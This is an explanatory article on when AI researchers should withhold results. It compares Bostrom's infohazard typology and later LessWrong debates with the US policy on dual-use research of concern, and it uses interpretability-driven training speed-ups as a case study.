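# Infohazards and dual-use research of concern: two framings of when to withhold AI research

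## Why AI researchers disagree about publishing

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long published what they find, and nobody has to approve a paper before it goes online. Some of them now argue for withholding knowledge that could do harm, either by not publishing it or by publishing it late, in part, or only to selected readers. Others think that withholding does more damage than it prevents. The choice is hardest when the same result would help make AI both safer and more powerful.

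Interpretability is the branch of AI safety that tries to explain what goes on inside a neural network. Suppose an interpretability researcher, while tracing how a network stores information from its training text, finds that one component does very little and that a network without it trains a third faster. She has to decide whether to post a finding that both explains the network and shows others how to train one faster.

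When a researcher publishes, other people can look for her mistakes, build on her work and give her credit, which helps when she applies for jobs and grants. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, list error-spotting, reproducibility and faster progress among the benefits of open science. But Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on alignment, the part of safety research concerned with AI systems' goals, and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim. This was a small pilot by one reader, but it suggests that publication makes checking possible without ensuring it.

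Reuse may be a stronger reason to publish. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a thread on LessWrong (an online forum where many readers worry about AI risk), one contributor points out that interpretability depends partly on software tools, which get good because thousands of people use and patch them. They would accept more capable AI six months sooner if it meant anyone could look inside their own models.

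If a researcher publishes her result, everybody gets the speed-up, including companies with no interest in her safety question, and she cannot take it back. Wasil and colleagues emphasize this asymmetry, since a researcher who withholds can always publish later. The asymmetry is weaker than it looks, because if she waits a year, the safety work that others would have built on her result in that time cannot be recovered either.

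### A case from 2022

Something close to this has happened. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had argued that language models pick up new tasks from a prompt largely by finding an earlier occurrence of a pattern and repeating what came next. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used that idea to diagnose why state space models, a rival to the standard Transformer design, were worse at language. A Transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare every word with every other, which takes a lot of computation on long texts. A state space model carries forward a running summary instead, which in theory takes less.

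One of the diagnostic tasks placed a marker in a string of 30 symbols and later asked for the symbol that had followed it. Small attention models solved it every time, while two existing state space designs scored 36% and 7%, against 5% for guessing. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs could not recall what came after an event or compare symbols across the string, so they built a layer, H3, that did both and scored 100%. H3 came within 0.4 points of a Transformer on ordinary web text in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. With a new algorithm for running it on current chips, it trained four to eight times faster than attention on long sequences. A few months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) again took their test tasks from interpretability work in *Hyena Hierarchy*, and their model matched a Transformer of 335 million parameters with 20% less computation.

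*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about the two papers, judged that they would probably not hasten advanced AI by much, but that they showed people who want AI to advance more slowly had a real reason to worry. One reply objected that no advance credited to interpretability had reached the leading models, but conceded that a single idea that worked at scale could matter a great deal, because so few do. By 2025, a descendant of Hyena had worked at scale in a niche, as the basis of Evo 2, a model of genomes. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it trained 1.2 to 2.9 times faster than optimized Transformers at 40 billion parameters. The paper also notes that earlier hybrids of this kind had struggled to replace the Transformer for language.

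Interpretability research contributed to faster training, though it is hard to say how much. The speedup itself came from less computation and better use of the chips, but interpretability supplied the tests that researchers used to make a less compute-intensive layer good enough to be worth speeding up.

### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or cheaper to train. Safety research tries to make them behave as intended, or to reduce the harm they do. According to Navaie, capabilities work has to show what a system can do, while alignment work must show what nobody can make it do. This distinguishes their aims well enough but not their by-products, which also matter when deciding whether to publish.

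*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls these by-products capabilities externalities and proposes measuring them by checking whether a new safety method also raises scores that track general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The paper shows that some methods improve the detection of anomalous inputs with little effect on general ability. An insight into how networks store information cannot be scored this way until somebody builds something with it, and that person may be a stranger to the researchers who published it, as Fu and colleagues were to those at Anthropic.

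The label "safety" is no guide either. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that many people assume research is relevant to safety when a safety team or a famous safety researcher releases it. It also warns that companies can present capability gains as safety gains whenever scores on the safety benchmark rise with general ability.

The bluntest argument for caution comes from a commenter in the LessWrong thread, who writes that it is "all one tech tree". Just as the same physics underlies reactors and bombs, the commenter argues, the same theory of neural networks will help people both control them and strengthen them. An opposing commenter replies that publishing plainly helps safety catch up, because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities. This commenter adds that plenty of people are trying hard to get more out of training and mostly failing, so someone who isn't trying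 will rarely succeed by accident.

These two disagree less than it seems about the interpretability tools they had. The cautious commenter thought the tools were too weak to help capabilities or to help alignment much. They disagree about what would happen if interpretability became good, and H3 and Hyena cannot settle that because they date from a time when it was still weak.

### Misuse and acceleration

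People who want to withhold a result may fear misuse, where someone deliberately uses the paper to hurt others, or acceleration, where publication leads to more capable AI sooner. Some consider acceleration harmful even when nobody intends harm.

Evidence about misuse can be fairly concrete. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) notes that one publication can help both attackers and defenders, and argues that the balance depends on factors such as how much protection costs and how many people could reproduce the work. Experts can investigate these factors. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. Five days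 earlier Anthropic had published a different attack in full. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that this attack concerned newer encryption standards and needed a kind of quantum computer that does not yet exist. The two decisions are consistent with judging the risk of misuse by whether an attack threatens systems that people rely on today and whether defenders can replace those systems in time.

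The argument that acceleration is harmful depends on other people's incentives, with no attacker to identify or system to patch. Wasil and colleagues argue that when results spread, more companies get close to the frontier, each feels more pressure to cut back on precautions, and the least careful gains the most. They cite GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, whose release probably sped up imitation through publicity and the technical insights it revealed. To show that a particular paper did harm in this way, one would have to know how much later the field would have found the same result, whether the gain holds up in large models, and whether having it sooner is worse. The H3 line of research took more than two years to produce even a partial answer to the second question.

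Researchers have to guess how much publication norms matter because they lack evidence. Two commenters in the LessWrong thread disagreed about the effects, and neither had data. One guessed that norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%, and so change the chance of human extinction by between 0.1% and 1%, depending on one's other beliefs. The other agreed that norms could have a large effect, but expected them to slow interpretability as well and do more harm than good. Wasil and colleagues favor more withholding, but expect it to have only a small effect on when very advanced AI arrives. Their argument depends more on who develops it and how many developers are competing.

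Another view is that openness could slow AI development. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a proposed arms-control deal in which the United States and China would let each other see all AI research and could then agree to ban whatever alarmed them. Transparency would slow development under that deal because it could lead to a ban, but a lone researcher who posts a training trick has no such agreement to rely on.

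### Results and trained models

Much of the public argument has been about whether to release models. In February 2019, OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, citing fears of malicious use. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) record in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that some researchers supported the decision, while others called it futile or a way to create hype. The issue has grown as models have advanced. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI fear their unreleased models are too unsafe to release.

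The dispute over infohazards and dual-use research is mainly about results (methods, measurements, proofs and explanations). Trained models matter to it only where a decision about one set a precedent, as with GPT-2. A trained model is a file of numbers that is expensive to produce. Its developer can keep the file on its own servers, answer users' requests from there, filter the answers and cut off anyone who abuses the service. Anyone who understands a result, however, can use it for free and pass it on, and no one can revoke access. Rivals can also reach the same result independently, so a researcher who withholds one may gain only a few months.

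### Open publication as the default

Machine learning researchers typically post a paper on a public preprint server as soon as they think it is ready, and conferences review it for quality afterward. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) adds that researchers often post their models or complete source code too, which conflicts with efforts to keep dangerous applications out of the wrong hands. Researchers are strongly attached to openness. Whittlestone and Ovadya point to the 2018 backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that planned to charge readers for access. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, respondents thought that authors should almost always share their results and a detailed description of their methods. The survey also found interest in steps against misuse, so researchers who believe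 in openness can still care about risk.

AI researchers follow the norm of openness unevenly. Few release everything needed for a straightforward replication, and companies often publish nothing. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study of all 317 AI start-ups that had reached a valuation above $1 billion by 2025. More than half had never taken the lead on a paper or preprint, although the count excluded blog posts and technical reports. One researcher quoted in the report said that AI companies gain little by disclosing their advances. Because much research is already withheld for commercial reasons, anyone who cites safety as a reason to withhold has to show that their motive is different.

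Researchers can only partly avoid the problem by choosing harmless topics. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) observes that much of machine learning develops general abilities that people can then apply to many purposes. Researchers therefore still have to decide what to release, and Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most disagreement over these decisions comes more from differing beliefs than from differing values. People disagree about the risks, including the risk that secrecy concentrates power in a few rich laboratories, and about whether restriction works when another group may soon publish the same thing. In 2019, they also disagreed about whether much more dangerous systems were coming soon enough to justify preparing for them. The cryptographic discoveries of 2026 go a long way toward settling that last point for misuse, but do nothing to settle it for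 acceleration.

### Two vocabularies

People who would depart from the default tend to use one of two framings. The first is the *infohazard*, short for information hazard. The term comes from a 2011 typology by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and means a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The rationalist community around LessWrong adopted the term, and in 2022 a companion term, *exfohazard*, appeared on the forum for information that harms others if it spreads but does not harm the person who learns it. Academic writers have begun to use the vocabulary too. Navaie's proposed code for alignment research, for example, includes a procedure for adjudicating infohazards. People who use this framing assume that whoever holds the information can foresee the harm and has a duty to keep quiet.

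The term *dual-use research of concern* comes from government oversight of the life sciences. From 2012 until July 2026, the US government used it for work reasonably expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could misuse with serious, broad consequences. Funding agencies, universities and biosecurity specialists use the term, and some writers on AI have borrowed from it. Wasil and colleagues studied the life sciences, computer security and nuclear technology before recommending that AI companies set up review boards for catastrophic risk. The term presupposes an institution above the researcher, with the authority to examine the work and some means of stopping it.

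The choice of term therefore largely determines who decides whether to publish and by what standard. If the interpretability researcher asks whether her speed-up is an infohazard, she judges it herself, consulting friends as reviewers and using her own estimate of the damage as the threshold. If she asks whether it is dual-use research of concern, she leaves those matters to a committee and a written definition, which is about misapplication and does not clearly cover acceleration. The two framings most need comparing on how much harm is too much, who decides, who reviews, and whether withholding prevents the harm at all.

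Who decides whether to publish is already a practical question. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of a newly discovered encryption weakness through classified channels. Its chief technology officer told journalists that the discovery was valid, but said the US National Security Agency was the one to ask why the details were not public.

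## Infohazards and exfohazards

People often keep others ignorant on purpose, though few defend ignorance in general. Courts keep some information from jurors, journals hide the names of reviewers, and firms guard trade secrets. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogs and names the ways true information can hurt people, so that the less obvious ones are harder to overlook. AI researchers who want to withhold results took their vocabulary from this paper, although it covers far more than research and gives almost no advice on what to withhold.

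### Bostrom's typology

Bostrom's definition excludes falsehoods, because it is usually obvious how they do damage, but includes true information that only might spread. It is broad enough to cover harm that is trivial, that falls on one person while others gain, or that is deserved. For example, a criminal faces an information hazard, from his own point of view, if someone might tell the police where he is.

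Bostrom sorts these risks by the harm the information does and by how it travels, for which he distinguishes six modes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, and an attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something people could already have known. The other three modes have less to do with research papers. A template hazard arises when people copy an example, such as a bad role model. A signaling hazard comes from what an action reveals about the person who does it, which is why serious academics may avoid a topic that attracts cranks. An evocation hazard comes from how something is presented, because a vivid description can set off a reaction that dry prose would not.

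The sorting by effect has six groups, most of which contain several named types.

| Group | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|
| Adversarial risks | An enemy obtains the blueprints of a country's new weapons |
| Risks to social organization and markets | Customers know their genetic risks, insurers don't, and health insurance collapses |
| Risks of irrationality and error | People who have just seen a high number on a wheel of fortune guess that Africa has more countries |
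| Risks to valuable states and activities | A relative gives away the result of a match that someone was saving for later |
| Risks from information technology systems | Corrupted software disrupts the financial system |
| Risks from development | Basic physics lays the foundations for the atomic bomb |

A single piece of information can fall under several modes and several effects. The types most relevant to AI research are idea and attention hazards among the modes, and enemy and development hazards among the effects.

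### Idea and attention hazards

Bostrom's main example of an idea hazard is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. A well-prepared team may need only the idea, because it can work out the details. Sometimes a demonstration alone is enough, since a rival who knows that something can be done is more likely to try it and to keep going. An AI company that announces a striking result has therefore released the idea, even if it withholds data such as the method.

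Attention hazards arise because there are many ways to do harm and an attacker has to find an effective one. If defenders talk mostly about viral attacks, the attacker may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives. The better defenders get at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to the attacker. Bostrom thinks that discussing an idea can do further harm even after it is public.

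Some historical evidence supports this. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, report that when Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful and developed its own. They also trace al-Qaeda's bioterrorism program to American worries about bioterrorism. More recently, a laboratory assembled horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from DNA it had ordered commercially. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, points out that specialists already knew this was feasible, because others had built far larger genomes. Most people would not have made the connection until news articles spelled it out. Esvelt doesn't point to anyone who misused the work, so the case shows how awareness spreads but not whether harm follows. He followed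 his own advice by leaving the citations out of a paragraph about other dangerous material already online.

Withholding can create an attention hazard too. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. *Can Knowledge Hurt You?*, Liu and Writer's 2025 script for an educational video, gives a more serious example: the Smyth report, the official American account of how the first atomic bombs were made. Between two editions, the publishers cut a few sentences about an effect that had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford from working. Soviet researchers learned from the cut that the effect mattered.

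### Enemy and development hazards

An enemy hazard arises when information strengthens an enemy or possible enemy. A country's own research can create this hazard, because spies steal designs and rivals copy what they see. Bostrom suggests that the United States might be wise to develop electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics, slowly because it depends on electronics more than its adversaries do.

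He then argues that developing a new weapon can make a country less safe even if the weapon doesn't favor the enemy. If secrecy can keep a leading country only about one generation of weapons ahead of its rivals, developing new generations faster doesn't extend its lead, and both sides reach more destructive weapons sooner. A country that is already far ahead may be safer if it advances only as fast as it must to stay there. Bostrom was writing about armies, but many people who worry about acceleration in AI reason similarly about the leading companies.

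A development hazard is the risk that progress in some field will give people new capabilities with bad consequences, regardless of who is competing at the time. Bostrom's example is the physics of the decades before the Second World War, including the basic research in quantum and particle physics on which the atomic bomb depended. Many physicists had entered the field for the joy of discovery and found themselves complicit in perhaps 200,000 deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bostrom thinks that scientists today, who know this history, have less excuse for assuming that nothing very bad can come of their work. He also counts medical advances that save infants as development hazards, because they might lead to overpopulation, but adds that an advance can carry such a risk and still be well worth pursuing.

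AI research falls mainly under Bostrom's category of development hazards. His table also has an entry called "artificial intelligence hazard", but that refers to the danger from a very clever program, which he mostly doesn't count as an information hazard. Research that leads to such a program is an information hazard, as is research that leads to any other dangerous technology. Development hazards include technologies that are likely to cause a severe accident as well as those that many people could abuse, so the typology can cover research that speeds up dangerous AI even if no reader means harm.

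Several of these labels could apply to the interpretability researcher's training speed-up. Her finding is an idea hazard even if she posts no code. If the same observation already appears in a little-noticed appendix, a popular blog post about it is an attention hazard. The finding is also a development hazard for the world and, if she works for a company, what Bostrom calls an intellectual property hazard, because competitors would gain from it. The labels help her see how harm might come about, but they aren't enough to decide whether she should post.

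### What Bostrom left open

Bostrom describes his paper as a catalogue and says he will not try to determine how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He writes that often "the best response is no response", because the benefits may be so large that society still invests too little in finding things out, and because ignorance has its own dangers. When a response is needed, he suggests alternatives to secrecy, such as putting less effort into a line of research, presenting the material differently, or publishing more when partial information is causing the harm. He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders who owe their power to secrets.

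Bostrom ends the paper by describing two possible attitudes, without choosing between them. Universities could give up their unconditional commitment to truth and consider which areas of knowledge to promote, leave alone or impede. Or they could keep the commitment, on the grounds that attempts to control inquiry are more dangerous than most of what inquiry uncovers. Bostrom observes that the best argument for keeping it may itself rest on an information hazard, since people who see exceptions to the norm of truthfulness may stop respecting it.

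Bostrom sets no threshold of harm and names nobody who should apply one. He comes closest under the first attitude, where he remarks that scholars are biased in favor of their own fields, so less prejudiced outsiders should take part in the deliberations. Later writers have sometimes attributed more to the paper than it contains. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) cites it for the claim that some research is too hazardous to conduct at all. Bostrom mentions actively impeding some areas of knowledge, but only as part of an attitude he describes without adopting, and he offers no test for identifying those areas.

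### How the word changed

"Information hazard" soon became "infohazard", and its meaning changed too. Bostrom defines the hazard as a risk, which depends on who learns the information and what else they know. *Information Hazards*, LessWrong's reference page, defines an infohazard as the information itself, if it could harm people who know it or others. This definition makes it easier to call a finding hazardous regardless of who knows it.

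A bigger confusion was about who an infohazard harms. Many readers had met the word in fiction, especially on the SCP Foundation, a collaborative horror-writing site, where it means knowledge that harms the person who has it. An early model was a 1988 story by David Langford about an image that kills anyone who sees it. Real examples are milder, such as a spoiler or a tune stuck in one's head. By 2020 people on LessWrong were using "infohazard" both for knowledge that harms its holder and for things like bomb designs, which don't harm the designer. One contributor proposed calling the self-harming kind "cognitohazards". In the same month Michael Aird, writing for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, called it a misunderstanding to limit the term to that kind, and pointed out that the hazards most worth worrying about usually harm other people. He also advised against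 applying the label to all of biology, and suggested the term "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm.

In July 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and one of the best-known writers on AI risk, proposed keeping "infohazard" for the unusual case of information that people would themselves prefer not to be told. Someone halfway through a novel, for example, might pay a penny to avoid hearing the ending. A friend who keeps quiet about it is protecting the reader, whereas an ordinary secret usually protects the person who keeps it. He contrasted this with a hypothetical cheap way to make nuclear weapons out of household materials. Knowing the method would not hurt the average person, who might even profit by selling it, but society would prefer that nobody knew. Yudkowsky feared that using the same word for both would make information that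 is dangerous in ordinary ways seem slightly mystical, as if it harmed people just by being known to them.

Yudkowsky needed a new word for the mundane kind of infohazard and considered "malinfo" and "sociohazard". A reader suggested "outfohazard". Yudkowsky liked it but said his mind kept changing it to "exfohazard", so that was probably what the word should be.

Several readers objected that "infohazard" already had a settled meaning. One replied that people in biodefense used it in Bostrom's broad sense, that the self-harming sense was quite uncommon, and that those who used the term in their work should be allowed to keep it. Lewis and colleagues and Esvelt had indeed both adopted Bostrom's concept in 2018, in papers for biologists and risk analysts. Official writing on AI has since adopted it too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "information hazards" for information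 that may be harmful to share, and gives them as one reason it is hard for researchers to measure how much AI would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. "Exfohazard" has survived mostly on LessWrong and in related communities.

The newer term, "exfohazard", is narrower than Bostrom's "infohazard". Yudkowsky used it for information that does net damage if many people know it, so anyone who calls a finding an exfohazard in his sense has already concluded that it should not spread. Calling it an infohazard in Bostrom's sense doesn't imply that conclusion. Liu and Writer use "exfohazard" more loosely, applying it also to trade secrets and military plans, whose spread can harm one side while helping another.

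Some commenters thought that both words made suppression sound too respectable. An organization could call information about a leader's bad behavior an infohazard, and listeners might conclude that everyone was better off not knowing it. One commenter proposed that people should interpret the word, when used without explanation, as "information that I want suppressed" and ask for the reasons. Another replied that a dishonest person could make the same case in any vocabulary. That is true, but it also means that people need to give their reasons whichever word they use. Navaie similarly worries that an exception for infohazards in alignment research could become "a cover for selective opacity", and proposes that a committee decide on each restriction and that the publication name the committee's members.

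### Leake's case for keeping AI ideas private

The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake made the strongest case for withholding research in a 2024 post on LessWrong. Leake believes that building an aligned superintelligent AI is much harder than building an unaligned one, and that far more people, with far more money, are working on the easier task. The outcome, in Leake's view, then depends on which group finishes first. Researchers should therefore ask whether a result helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, because helping alignment is not enough to justify sharing it.

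Leake thinks that very little research passes, because any design for an aligned system is a few changes away from a design for an unaligned one, and methods for making AI understandable or helpful are useful to everyone who builds it. Leake also suspects that people drawn to alignment tend to reason better and so depend less on other people's ideas, in which case publication would help other AI developers more. Leake concludes that nearly all ideas about AI, including interpretability results, should be shared only privately among trusted alignment researchers. When asked where researchers could do this, Leake admitted that no infrastructure for it existed and advised them to keep their ideas to themselves.

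Much of the post answers excuses for sharing hazardous ideas. When people say an idea is already out there, Leake responds with what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, though without using the term. Leake argues that ideas can be more or less widely known, that few people spend their attention on the ideas that would help them most, and that if a ship has 85% sailed, there is still no reason to bring it to 87%. Leake also argues that a warning label doesn't help, because it tells readers which ideas are powerful, and that a single post's effect matters even if it is small, because it is still in the wrong direction.

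An earlier LessWrong discussion contains a simple model that helps to test this. Suppose that alignment and capabilities each have a finish line. Let the field advance by *a* units of alignment and *c* units of capabilities a year, and let a publication add Δ*a* and Δ*c*. It brings the alignment finish forward by Δ*a*/*a* years and the capabilities finish by Δ*c*/*c* years, so publishing helps alignment to win if

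Δ*a*/Δ*c* > *a*/*c*.

To be worth publishing, a result has to have a higher ratio of alignment to capabilities progress than the rest of the field's output. If the field produced one unit of alignment progress and ten of capabilities progress a year, a paper worth 0.1 units of alignment and 0.5 of capabilities would bring alignment forward by about five weeks and capabilities by less than three. Publishing it would be the right choice even though it contributes more to capabilities in absolute terms.

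In this model, the small size of the alignment field is a reason to publish, because a slow-moving field gains more time from each unit of help. Leake cites it as a reason for silence. One commenter on Leake's post argued that if at least ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and they are about equally able, then capabilities progress would rise by less than a tenth even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities. A norm of silence that halved the speed of safety research would do far more harm. Under the model, a researcher whose work is usually much better than the field's average mix should still hold back a result that only just beats that mix, because the result also has to be compared with her own future work.

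Leake can answer that the true value of Δ*a* is close to zero for most of what people call alignment research. In a long reply, one critic identified this as the real disagreement and agreed that if such work did nothing for alignment, people ought to stop publishing it and perhaps stop doing it. Examples don't settle the question. One defender of Leake's view argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, had helped OpenAI turn an odd text predictor into a popular product. The commenter with the headcounts doubted that it had made so much difference.

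Other critics doubted that ideas are worth much to capabilities researchers. They argued that machine learning has more ideas than anyone can try, so people ignore those without strong experimental evidence, and the hard part is knowing which ones are right. This is a good reply to the fear of loose talk, but a weaker one in the case of Hungry Hungry Hippos, which took from interpretability a set of tests that showed which designs would work. The argument also depends on trials being expensive. If they become cheap, an untested idea is worth more to readers.

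Drawing attention to a paper may do less to speed up AI than Leake supposes. According to Lewis and colleagues, publicizing something easy to discover does little harm when the feared users are few and sophisticated, because they probably know it or soon will, but it can do a lot of harm when there are many unskilled ones. The companies most able to speed up AI are few and very sophisticated. They also have little time to read, so a pointer to the right paper could still help them, but probably less than a pointer to a weapon would help an amateur.

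Critics also said that withholding research would harm alignment itself, because the best people cannot think well under what one critic called "paranoid secrecy", newcomers who publish nothing cannot make a name for themselves, and a trusted circle chosen early on is unlikely to include everyone with a good idea. Theoretical physics would have lost Einstein, then an unknown patent clerk, if the physicists of his day had shared their work only privately. In the discussion, Leake conceded that research on what goals an AI should have, as opposed to how to instill them, was mostly fine to publish. He added that the post was partly meant to make people weigh the decision at all, since many published by default. This position is much easier to accept than the post's headline advice, and it doesn't require believing that most alignment research is worthless.

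### Potency and counterfactual rarity

In February 2020, Aird and colleagues, again for Convergence Analysis, had already proposed a milder rule to spare researchers from worrying about everything. It applies only to information about advanced technologies or catastrophic risks. A researcher with such information should first consider its potency, meaning how many people it could affect, how strongly and for how long. If potency is low, she can go ahead.

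If the information's potency is high, she should consider its counterfactual rarity, which depends on how many people already know it or would soon learn it anyway. The fact that nuclear weapons are possible is extremely potent but not at all rare, so nobody gains by hiding it, and effort is better spent on controlling nuclear materials. A new way to engineer a virus might be both potent and rare. Under the rule, information must be both before she needs to think hard about the hazard and consider limiting what she develops or shares.

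Aird and colleagues list the options roughly from mild to drastic. An AI safety researcher might publish as normal, finish the work and wait before deciding, describe it in dry language that attracts less notice, leave part of it out, or show it to a few experienced colleagues first. More drastically, she might drop the project, discreetly look for others doing the same work and try to dissuade them, or destroy her notes. Aird and colleagues say little about which option suits which case.

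The rule asks for a judgment that is easier to make than Leake's, since a researcher can often make a fair guess at whether others are close to the same result. In AI she may guess badly, because companies don't publish much of what they know. Rarity also has to be judged relative to an audience. The horsepox method was common knowledge among synthetic biologists but rare among everybody else, so a researcher who considered only her own colleagues would have called it safe to publicize. Aird and colleagues warn that someone could cause harm by describing a technology from the academic journals to security officials who had never read them. But they don't include this warning in the rule, so a user could easily miss it.

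The potency of the researcher's speed-up depends on whether the gain holds in the largest models, and its rarity depends on whether the leading companies have already found it. If they have, publishing it gives them nothing new, though it may help smaller developers catch up. If they haven't, the rule requires her to think further but doesn't specify how.

### The call for a shared policy

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, had such cases in mind when she wrote a September 2020 Alignment Forum post calling for an AI infohazard policy. She thought it was unreasonable to expect every researcher to solve the problem alone, since it requires knowledge of how technologies progress as well as of AI. Organizations might have internal rules, but as far as she knew they didn't share or coordinate them, and rules that made sense for each group could still lead to a bad outcome overall.

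She did not propose a policy herself, but said one should include criteria for publication, people to ask for advice, and instructions for handling a result that should stay private, including who might see it and what experiments were safe to run. She expected the right answer to change over time. She thought most results should be published while no single group can build safe advanced AI by itself, because alignment is then a collective effort, but that the case for secrecy becomes stronger once one group might manage it alone. She also wanted the policy to cover extreme situations, even if they might be rare, because so much could depend on them.

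The discussion soon ran into a problem. A useful policy would have to list what current systems lack that much more powerful ones would need, so that researchers could judge how close a result comes to supplying it. But that list might itself be an infohazard, and secret guidelines would be hard to debate or to get anyone to follow. One commenter preferred case-by-case judgment, with the firm rule that a researcher should talk to a few senior colleagues before publishing anything doubtful. The commenter also noted that AI research has a wide middle ground between secret and well known, since many papers appear online and almost nobody reads them. A researcher could publish a borderline result that way and not advertise it. Two years later, Conjecture, an AI safety company, published one of the few attempts at a full internal policy.

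Another commenter told Kosoy to start by reading the extensive literature on dangerous information in nuclear, biological and chemical research. The commenter also pointed her to posts from Convergence Analysis, which she found potentially valuable but short on concrete procedures. They disagreed more sharply about who should write the rules. The commenter thought it unwise for alignment researchers to decide among themselves what to keep from the public, without the wider machine learning community whose work was at stake. Kosoy replied that she wanted guidelines for her own research and for others who shared her assumptions. She said that most machine learning researchers did not share them, and that she wanted to withhold information from those researchers because she thought much of their work was actively harmful.

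## Dual-use research of concern in the life sciences

When Kosoy asked for a shared policy in 2020, American biologists had been working under one for years. That policy set out who had to identify a dangerous project, who would review it and how long each step could take. The US government has rewritten the rules twice since then, and in July 2026 it dropped the label "dual-use research of concern" (DURC) from them. The label's exact meaning still matters because people who argue about publishing continue to use it.

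### The Fink report

In early 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally created a virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. That autumn, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and senators. A committee of the US National Research Council, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, then considered how to keep terrorists from exploiting biology without seriously hindering research. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, is usually called the Fink report.

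The committee named seven "experiments of concern", which it thought informed colleagues should discuss before anyone carried them out, or at least before anyone published them in full. These were experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
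- change which species a pathogen infects;
- help a pathogen evade diagnosis or detection;
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

Each item describes a possible result of an experiment, without specifying a particular germ. The committee did not propose banning any of these experiments. It wanted them reviewed by the biosafety committees that universities already had for genetic engineering, and it wanted journals to take responsibility for what they published. It also asked for a national advisory board, and in 2004 the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could only advise.

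### The policies of 2012 and 2014

The United States issued its first policy on DURC on March 29, 2012, during an argument over two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The policy applied to federal agencies rather than to scientists. An agency that funded life-sciences research had to regularly review its projects, identify any DURC, weigh the risks against the benefits and make sure someone managed the risks. It could ask for changes to an experiment, tighter security or a plan for communicating the results. If these were not enough, it could ask the scientists to cut details from a paper, or it could classify the work or stop funding it.

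The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) proposed a second policy in February 2013. *Regulating Dangerous Research* (Yandell) linked the proposal to the same argument, during which bird flu researchers had voluntarily halted their work. The final version, from September 2014, assigned duties to universities and other research institutions. OSTP explained in the Federal Register's *Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) that institutions know best what happens in their own laboratories.

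Both policies covered the same narrow set of projects. Research had to involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins, among them Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and botulinum toxin, and it had to produce, aim to produce, or be reasonably likely to produce one of seven listed effects. These effects largely followed the Fink committee's list, but the policies added making a population more susceptible to an agent and recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

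Suppose a microbiologist wants to learn how the plague bacterium might become resistant to a standard antibiotic, so that doctors can have another ready. Her project involves a listed agent and a listed effect, so the policies apply. They would not apply if she used an unlisted bacterium, or a strain that the government recognized as weakened, however worrying her results were.

### The definition, clause by clause

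A project that met both conditions counted as DURC only if reviewers judged that it also fit the definition. The definition began with life-sciences research that people could reasonably anticipate, "based on current understanding", would yield something dangerous. Reviewers therefore had to judge by what they knew at the time. The government later explained that an outcome was reasonably anticipated if experts in the field would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". The experts did not need to be confident of it, though a technically possible but highly unlikely outcome did not count.

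The research can yield "knowledge, information, products, or technologies", so both a paper and a vial of virus can qualify. The 2014 wording required that someone could misapply the result "directly", which seems to exclude a basic discovery that is many steps from a weapon. The misapplication also had to pose a significant threat, with broad potential consequences for public health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment, supplies and equipment, or national security.

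The definition doesn't mention benefits, which reviewers weighed only after deciding that a project was DURC. It doesn't cover accidents either, because a laboratory leak is not a misapplication. The government addressed some of that risk in 2017, in separate guidance on work that might create a pandemic pathogen.

### From investigator to risk mitigation plan

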